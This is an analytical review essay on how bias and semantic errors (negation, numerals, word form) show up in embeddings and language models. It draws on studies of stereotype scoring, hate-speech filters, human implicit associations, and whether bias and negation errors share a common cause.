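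Both phrases are more probable after "girls". A test that used only the first column would report that the model considers girls better at maths, and one that used only the second would report the reverse. Stepanova and colleagues subtract one difference from the other:

$$B=\big(-3.15+2.82\big)-\big(-3.26+2.78\big)=-0.33+0.48=0.15$$

The positive result links being good at maths more with boys than with girls, but only weakly. If these two phrases were the only possible endings, the same figures would give "good at math" a 53% share after "boys" and a 49% share after "girls".

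The contradictions are less common than they would be by chance. If the results for a trait and its opposite were independent, and each was equally likely to favour either group, half of the stereotypes would give contradictory results. The newer models therefore respond to a reversal of meaning most of the time. Other changes of wording still affect how strong a stereotype appears relative to others. When Stepanova and colleagues split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two random halves, the strength rankings from the two halves correlated at only 0.62 to 0.68 on average.

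### "Surgeon" and "surgeons"

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing a noun's form changes its bias score. They used 230 occupations whose singular, plural and two capitalised forms all had vectors in the Google News embedding. On the she–he projection, "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female.

They compared the projection, RIPA (which keeps the word's vector at its original length) and a neighbour score, the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours that lean female minus the share that lean male. They measured agreement about direction with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

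| Change | Projection | RIPA | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular to plural ("professors") | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| First letter capitalised ("Professor") | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| All capitals ("PROFESSOR") | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Different gender pair | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The first three rows are averages over ten gender pairs. If half of the occupations leaned toward each gender, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that the singular and plural forms leaned the same way for three quarters of the occupations, compared with half by chance.

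Much of this instability could come from occupations with scores near zero. Suppose "surgeon" and "surgeons" have a cosine of 0.7. Their vectors, scaled to length one, are then 0.77 apart. If the difference between them points in an arbitrary direction in 300 dimensions, its component along any fixed direction is typically $0.77/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.045. The vectors for "she" and "he" have a cosine of 0.61, so the difference between them has length 0.88, and the score shifts by about 0.04. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.053 across the vocabulary, so a shift of 0.04 is enough to move many words across zero but would seldom reverse the direction of a strongly gendered one. Zhang and colleagues report only direction for plurals, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the strongly gendered occupations were stable.

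Changing the gender pair also altered the size of the scores, moving an occupation's score by at least one standard deviation in 66% to 71% of cases on average, so words near zero cannot be the whole explanation. Even capitalising the pair had an effect. For the projection, agreement was 0.65 between "she–he" and "She–He" but 0.03 between "gal–guy" and "Gal–Guy", perhaps partly because "Guy" is also a man's name.

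Zhang and colleagues also tried 13 pairs of male and female animal names, such as "hen" and "rooster". The projection onto she–he had a kappa of 0.54, which for this balanced list means it sorted 20 of the 26 words correctly. Some of the errors are understandable, because a word like "lion" can refer to either sex.

A change of form should sometimes alter the score. BehnamGhader and Milios found that the Persian model strongly linked "Americans", but not "people from the United States", with negative adjectives. They explain that Iranian media mostly use "Americans" to mean the American government, so the two phrases have different meanings in the model's training text despite having the same dictionary meaning. A tester who gets different results for two forms therefore has to check how writers use each one before concluding that the score is wrong.

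### Whether "X are lazy" means all, most or some

Stereotypes are usually stated as plurals without a quantity word such as "all" or "some", as in "X are lazy". Linguists call such sentences generics, and the share of the group they are true of varies. "Insects have six legs" is true of almost all insects, while "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true of fewer than 1% of mosquitoes. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, used three sizes of the Mistral language model to test which quantity word best fits a generic.

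They put "all", "most" or "some" in front of the sentence and measured how surprising the model found the words $t_i$ that describe the group:

$$H=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

$P$ is the set of positions of those words, and $t_{<i}$ is the text before each one. The best quantifier is the one with the lowest $H$. If "lazy" is easier to predict after "all X are" than after "some X are", "all" fits better. For ordinary generics, "all" and "most" each fit best about 40% of the time, and "some" about 18%.

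The researchers then tested 504 stereotypes on the smallest Mistral model. "All" was the most common result for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones. Replacing the plural noun with "people who are X" made "some" the most common result for negative stereotypes about real groups. "All" was also a less common result for these groups in a version of the model trained to follow instructions.

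Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues treat "all" as a sign of prejudice, but their results for invented groups suggest another explanation. For sentences such as "craguils are murderers", "all" was the most common result even in the "people who are" version. The model cannot have learned a stereotype about craguils, so the result must come from the insult or the form of the sentence. People may write "all" more often when they make extreme accusations or reject them, as in "not all X are criminals". The stereotypes about real groups also came from different sources, the negative ones from offensive posts and the positive ones from traditions and culture, so they may differ in other ways besides being negative or positive.

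A bias score should fall much further for "No X are lazy" than for "Not all X are lazy". The first sentence rejects the stereotype completely, while the second allows that most X are lazy, and a speaker can say it while holding the prejudice. A test that checks only whether the score falls after a negation would miss this difference.

### Denials that a filter removes as hate

Online platforms use automatic filters to find hate speech, and a filter that reacts to the words of a stereotype will also catch people who reject it. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at organisations that monitor online hate, several of whom worried that systems flag people who quote hateful posts to object to them. The researchers then wrote 3,728 short test cases.

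The researchers tested two BERT models, each with further training on a different set of labelled tweets, and two commercial filters, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, with the gaps in the test sentences filled by one of the seven groups:

| Example | Correct label | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
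|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrant lives do not matter." | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| "No immigrant deserves to die." | not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." | not hateful | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| "I live with two immigrants." | not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

SiftNinja's high scores on harmless sentences mean little, because it flagged only 9% of the hateful ones. For the other systems, the last row helps to separate errors caused by the group name from errors caused by negation. The first BERT model flagged most neutral sentences that named a group, so its failure on denials may have nothing to do with negation. Perspective accepted 84% of the neutral sentences but only 5 of the 133 denials. A group name alone usually did not trigger it, so words like "die" probably did, and "no" did not cancel them.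 Perspective also scored 96% on sentences like "immigrant lives do not matter", but Röttger and colleagues do not report a matching test with the "not" removed, so this score does not show that it handled the negation.

These filters are old, and later versions of the test have kept the negated sentences. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, *SGHateCheck* (2024) covers languages spoken in Singapore, and *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) uses examples written by a language model. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese and found that recent language models still struggle with replies that condemn hate. Explaining the task more fully does not reliably help. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three language models with definitions of hate speech that varied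 in detail, and the effect on performance differed between models.

Commercial filters can also treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) sent more than five million queries to five of them. In one dataset with 200 toxic and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. The audit did not test denials separately, but a denial also has to name the group.

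Such mistakes harm the people the filter should protect and those who defend them. Röttger and colleagues point out that flagging replies to hate undermines efforts to fight it. A company that used a filter like Perspective to clean a model's training text would also delete many rejections of prejudice, leaving the model fewer to learn from.

The evidence about retrieval is less direct. Embedding search often returns documents that the query excludes, so a search for a stereotype will probably also return denials of it. This does little harm if somebody reads the results, but a researcher who estimated how common a prejudice is by counting posts with embeddings close to that of "women are bad at maths" would also count posts that argue against it.

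## Whether one cause explains the bias and the errors

A search for posts similar to "women are bad at maths" finds a stereotype and fails to separate it from its denials. This suggests that bias and semantic errors may have the same origin. The argument for a common cause has four steps:

1. Training places words and texts close together when they share contexts.
2. Stereotypes, opposites and numerals all affect those contexts. Writers use similar words around "nurse" and "woman", around "hot" and "cold", and around "5" and "50".
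3. Cosine similarity measures the shared context, whatever the texts assert.
4. One process therefore creates unwanted associations, such as "nurse" with "woman", and loses needed distinctions, such as "safe" from "not safe".

This explanation fits static embeddings well, because word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words appear near each other. It is less convincing for current text embedding models.

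### Context is not the only training signal

Truong and colleagues make this argument for negation, attributing the high similarity between "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" to the distributional hypothesis. But MPNet, the model in their global warming example, had already been fine-tuned on about a billion sentence pairs. Some of these came from datasets with labelled contradictions, so shared context cannot be the whole explanation.

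Models may learn little from these labels because, as Sun and colleagues point out, many pairs labelled as implying each other differ only in wording or grammar. The team ran seven tests of implied meaning, speakers' attitudes and social meaning to see how much modern models improve on word matching. A baseline that only counted tokens averaged 62%. BERT-type models averaged 65% to 70%, and models built on large language models averaged 74% to 75%.

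Sun and colleagues call the gains marginal, which fits the older models better than the newer ones. The baseline scored 42% at identifying the political leaning of news articles, and the best model scored 72%. The gap was smaller for recognising a writer's stance, where the baseline scored 73% and the best model 84%.

Truong and colleagues also found that as few as 10,000 of their training examples improved MPNet's results on negation tests, so learning from context does not make the failure inevitable. In such models, bias could come mainly from the original training text, while negation errors persist because the later training includes too few examples of negation. The bias and the errors would then have different causes, even though both causes affect the same vectors.

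### Unwanted differences and missing differences

The two problems also depend on context differently. The vectors for "hot" and "cold" are too close because writers use the words in similar contexts, whereas gender bias requires the contexts of "he" and "she" to differ. If writers used the two pronouns in exactly the same way, their vectors would coincide, and no occupation could be closer to one than the other.

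A training method that captured context more accurately could therefore increase bias while reducing errors, because it would pick up more of the difference between "he" and "she" as well as between "formal" and "informal". Embedding algorithms differ in how accurately they represent the bias of their training text, which matters to researchers who use embeddings to study bias in the media. *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* (2022) compares the algorithms on text whose bias earlier research has described. For these researchers, a low bias score may be a sign of a poor embedding.

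The biases themselves may have several causes. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) found negative associations with working-class and middle-class status, boys, old people, plain looks, Islam, lack of religion and conservative politics. Gender bias often ran opposite to the direction usually reported. The study concludes that the origins of these associations are often unclear and that the single label "bias" probably should not cover them all.

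A defender of the common cause could argue that any pattern in the text will affect the vectors. That explains why embeddings contain associations in general, but not why particular ones are faults, since the same process places "coffee" near "cup" and makes search work.

Lynott, Walsh and colleagues note in *Are You What You Read?* (2019) that models based on word patterns capture associations whether they are harmless, socially harmful or accurate. Whether the link between "nurse" and "woman" is a fault depends on the standard chosen, but counting a denial as support for a claim is always an error.

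The stereotypes come from the content of the text, so if writers described men and women in the same ways, static embeddings trained on their text would lose most of their gender stereotypes. But the errors with negation and number would occur with almost any content, because people would still deny a claim in nearly the same words as they assert it, and would still write "5" and "50" before "mg".

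### What cosine similarity weighs

Of the four steps, the claim about cosine similarity applies most evenly to both problems. For vectors of length one, the cosine is $x^\top y$, which gives every direction the same weight. A more general score is

$$x^\top M\,y$$

where the matrix $M$ sets the weights. With $M=I-gg^\top$, the gender direction $g$ has a weight of zero, as in projection before rescaling. With $M=I+k\,nn^\top$, a direction $n$ that separates claims from denials has a weight of $1+k$. If a claim has a component of 0.2 along $n$ and its denial has −0.2, setting $k$ to 5 lowers the score between them by 5 × 0.04, or 0.2.

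Some repairs for negation and numerals add no information to the vectors, which weakens one objection to a common cause, that debiasing removes information while these repairs add it. Cao's method for negation only changes the weight of each position, and probes can recover numbers from vectors even when cosine similarity does not reflect them. The same kind of operation can also change either the bias or the errors. Counter-fitting moves antonyms apart, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used a similar method to move "she" and "housekeeper" together or apart.

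The objection is partly right. Training on denials and calculating a numeral's vector from its value do add information, and some models scored at chance on negation even when wording was matched. Debiasing is also meant to make gender irrelevant to similarity, whereas a document should score lower if it contains what a query excludes. Cosine similarity can give too much weight to one feature and too little to another, but it does not determine which stereotypes the vectors contain.

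### Associations and beliefs in people

WEAT is modeled on tests from psychology, and researchers disagree about whether those tests measure associations or beliefs. The dispute matters here because an association, unlike a belief, cannot be true or false. If negation also has no effect on human associations, the problem may lie in associations in general, not just in embeddings.

In *Reflective and Impulsive Determinants of Social Behavior* (2004), Strack and Deutsch proposed that two systems control social behaviour. A reflective system makes decisions from knowledge of facts and values, while an impulsive system works through associative links. In their theory, the reflective system applies negation.

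In *At the Boundaries of Automaticity* (2006), Deutsch, Gawronski and Strack had participants practise reversing the positive or negative value of words, as "no" does. Practice helped with those particular words but did not make negating faster in general. They also found that negating a word changed people's automatic reactions to it only if people remembered the negation together with the word. This could happen with a familiar phrase such as "no problem", which people may remember as a unit. Word2vec can similarly give a common phrase its own vector.

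*There was not, they did not*, a study of how negation can lead to false memories, summarises similar earlier results. In one line of research, "not sharp" made people quicker to recognise the word "piercing", much as "sharp" did. In some studies, negating a stereotype made it more active in people's minds.

De Houwer, Van Dessel and Moran (2020), in *Attitudes beyond associations*, dispute the associative explanation. They argue that evaluations depend on propositions, even when people make them quickly and unintentionally. A proposition specifies how things are related and can be true or false. "John loves Mary" specifies who loves whom, whereas an association only links John with Mary. Someone who often sees the two together could form the same association whether the pair are lovers, colleagues or enemies. Quick reactions can still be irrational on this view, because a person may automatically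 recall a false proposition.

An experiment that Peters and Gawronski reported in 2011 shows that information about truth can affect automatic reactions. Participants read about the good and bad behaviour of different people and learned that some of the statements were false. If they learned this only after reading everything, their automatic reactions to someone falsely described as behaving badly and someone falsely described as behaving well did not differ, although their deliberate judgements did. Peters and Gawronski concluded that truth affects automatic reactions when people can assess it quickly.

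The wording of a denial may matter too. *Just say no! (and mean it)* (2016) trained participants to respond to prejudiced information with either "No" or "That's wrong". Training with "No" did not significantly change automatic prejudice, but the study presents the more meaningful "That's wrong" as a way to change it.

De Houwer and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to prove what kind of representation people use. Their definition is still useful for embeddings because it concerns what information a system holds, not how the system stores it. Even a network of associations would count as propositional if it recorded relations that could be true or false, so a list of numbers could in principle represent a denial. It is an empirical question whether it does, and whether cosine similarity reflects the denial.

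Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019) argue in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* that WEAT mixes the attitudes people express openly with those they do not. Greenwald, one of the creators of the IAT, and his colleagues propose measuring assertions in text directly. Their method finds statements that mention a group together with a pleasant or unpleasant word, and a program classifies the sentiment of each whole statement as 1, 0 or −1. "This rose is not beautiful at all" therefore counts against roses, although "beautiful" is a pleasant word.

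The method classes statements that name a group as explicit, and statements about its members, identified by first names, as implicit. In the English Wikipedia, the explicit measure favoured African Americans and the implicit one favoured European Americans. The labels are questionable, because writing about a person called Jamal is no less deliberate than writing about African Americans, and the two kinds of statement may cover different subjects. Still, the method shows that a measure of bias can account for denials if it processes statements instead of comparing word vectors.

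### Neutral words in bad company

People usually write pleasant things about what they like, such as flowers. A match between human reactions and embeddings therefore doesn't show whether the language produced the reactions or a shared belief produced both. Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, tried to separate these possibilities with words that people consider neutral. People rate "cause" at 5.1 on a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), but the nouns that most often follow it include "death", "problems", "damage" and "pain".

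The researchers chose four neutral verbs that tend to appear with negative words ("cause", "commit", "ease" and "peddle") and four that tend to appear with positive words ("gain", "guarantee", "restore" and "provide"). They checked these choices using the Google News word2vec embedding and word lists from the original IAT. "Cause" was closer to unpleasant words, with an effect size of −1.05, and "restore" was closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 0.44.

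Students then saw a verb for a fifth of a second, followed by a word or picture that they had to classify as positive or negative. If a verb has a negative association, it should speed up responses to negative items. These are the average times in milliseconds for 89 students classifying pictures:

| Verb shown first | Negative picture | Positive picture |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | 569 | 615 |
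| Strongly positive | 612 | 567 |
| Neutral, with negative company | 582 | 613 |
| Neutral, with positive company | 628 | 576 |
| Control for the negative-company verbs | 573 | 592 |
| Control for the positive-company verbs | 586 | 600 |

The control verbs had the same average ratings as the verbs they were matched with, but did not tend to appear with such positive or negative words. They produced no significant effect. For the other neutral verbs, the words they tend to appear with had about as large an effect as meaning did for strongly positive or negative verbs. An earlier experiment with 78 students, which used target words instead of pictures, found smaller effects of 16 and 26 milliseconds in the same direction.

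Of the psychological studies cited here, Hauser and Schwarz's experiment best supports the part of the common-cause argument about bias, because it suggests that people can have an association without a matching belief. The verb "ease" also connects the experiment with negation. People write both "cause pain" and "ease pain", so the two verbs appear next to the same word despite having opposite effects on the pain. Hauser and Schwarz report averages over each group of four verbs, so their results do not show whether "ease" by itself produced a negative reaction.

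Eight verbs are a small sample. In the first experiment, the control verbs also produced a difference of 21 milliseconds for positive words, in the direction opposite to the usual effect, so something about individual verbs other than the words they usually appear with can produce differences of this size. The experiments also did not change which words usually appear together. Hauser and Schwarz acknowledge that existing negative associations could have led people to use "cause" with negative words, rather than the reverse.

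Comparing readers of different newspapers leaves the same uncertainty. Lynott and colleagues built an immigration IAT from words that were more negatively linked with immigration on the *Daily Mail*'s website than on the *Guardian*'s. *Daily Mail* readers averaged 0.91 and *Guardian* readers 0.79, where a higher score means a more negative association, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.062). Among people who read their paper at least weekly, the difference was larger and significant (0.91 against 0.75). This difference may arise because newspapers influence their readers, but readers also choose newspapers that suit their views.

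### Flawed tests as the shared element

Bias and semantic errors may also resemble each other because researchers tested for them in similarly misleading ways. The code behind the famous analogies could not return a word from the question, and the usual negation tests compared a sentence with a denial that shared most of its words and a paraphrase that shared few. In both cases, a strong similarity largely determined the result, but researchers attributed it to other causes, such as gender bias or a failure to represent "not".

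*Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) found that leading models tended to associate caring jobs with women and leadership with men, though the specific occupations varied somewhat between models. It also found that the results could change with the words used in the test. BehnamGhader and Milios consider this sensitivity to wording unsurprising in models that compute vectors from context.

Flawed tests explain why the first findings looked so dramatic, but they don't explain the bias and errors that remain after researchers correct the tests. Occupations still tend to follow stereotypes when projected onto a gender direction. Some models still can't separate agreement from contradiction when the wording is matched, and most perform poorly on number tests in which the right and wrong answers differ only in the numeral.

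The two explanations are also compatible. If shared context makes up most of a vector, it will cause errors in use and distort any test that does not control for it. Better tests could help distinguish the explanations, because if poor test design is all that links the bias and the errors, any correlation between them should disappear once researchers control for wording and word frequency.

### Do bias scores and errors vary together?

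If bias and semantic errors both come from reliance on shared context, models that rely on it less should be less biased and make fewer errors. Bias scores should therefore correlate with errors on negation and numbers across models and training methods. This prediction applies only to models trained on similar text, since some text may contain more stereotypes. It also assumes that the models differ in how much they rely on context. If they differ instead in how accurately they capture it, the correlation could be negative.

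The choice of bias score matters as well. Suppose a sentence's vector has one part for its subject and another, at right angles to the first, for what it asserts. Suppose also that a denial reverses the second part. If that part makes up a share $p$ of the squared length, then

$$\cos(\text{claim},\text{denial})=(1-p)-p=1-2p$$

Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers this cosine from 0.8 to 0.4. If sentences on different subjects are similar only because of their subject parts, their cosines are proportional to $1-p$ and all fall by 22%. Differences between those cosines, such as the gap between a nurse sentence's closeness to women and to men, also fall by 22%. But an effect size like WEAT's would not change, because the standard deviation it is divided by falls by 22% too. Researchers who used only effect sizes could therefore miss a common cause.

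No published study appears to have measured bias, negation errors and number errors together across embedding models. The closest is *UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (Li, Khot and colleagues, 2020), which measured bias and negation errors, but not number errors, in language models and question-answering systems. It tested three versions of each of five BERT-type models: the original, one trained further on the SQuAD question set, and one trained further on the NewsQA question set.

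Each test item mentions two people and asks a question that the text does not answer. In one, Gerald lives in the same city as Jennifer, and the question is "Who was a hunter?" The researchers also asked "Who can never be a hunter?" and repeated both questions with the names in the opposite order. They chose "never" because the models handled it and antonyms much better than "isn't". One model gave these scores:

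| Name mentioned first | Question | Gerald | Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald | Who was a hunter? | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Gerald | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Jennifer | Who was a hunter? | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Jennifer | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The first row alone suggests that the model associates hunting with Jennifer. To correct for the order of the names and for words that the model ignores, Li and colleagues average each person's scores over the two orders, subtract the average for the "never" question, and take half the difference between the two people:

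$$\tfrac12\big[(0.40-0.235)-(0.59-0.74)\big]\approx 0.16$$

The positive result means that the model associates hunting more with Gerald. (The paper prints 0.31, which leaves out the final halving.)

They measured negation errors by comparing one person's score on the ordinary question with the other person's score on the "never" question. With only two candidates, these should be equal, so the average gap is the error. The table compares it with the strongest association between gender and an occupation that they list for each question-answering model:

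| Model | SQuAD: gender bias | SQuAD: negation error | NewsQA: gender bias | NewsQA: negation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| BERT large | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Li and colleagues do not calculate a correlation, but across these ten models it is 0.38. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the figures are compatible with a strong relationship or none. The correlation is 0.75 for the SQuAD versions and 0.11 for the NewsQA versions.

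Even a much larger sample would not settle the question, because each score depends partly on the other problem. If a model gave the same scores to "who was" and "who can never be", the subtraction would make its bias score zero, however strongly it favoured Gerald. A model that gave both people 0.5 on every question would have a negation error of zero, even though it ignored "never". A model that always favoured the first name would have a large negation error, which would partly measure its sensitivity to word order.

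Researchers could run a better test by comparing two existing models, MPNet and HedgeMPNet, which is MPNet with further training on negated and hedged sentences. The two models share most of their training. The further training also improved classification scores, especially for sentiment, so it may have changed the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words that many bias tests use. Testing harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasantness, alongside the stereotypes would show whether any fall in bias was part of a general change.

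A test on numbers would provide the clearest evidence, because the extra training did not target them. If HedgeMPNet were also better than MPNet at telling 180 from 220 in questions with "above" and "below", that would suggest the training had reduced a general reliance on shared context. If only its handling of negation had improved, separate causes would be more likely.
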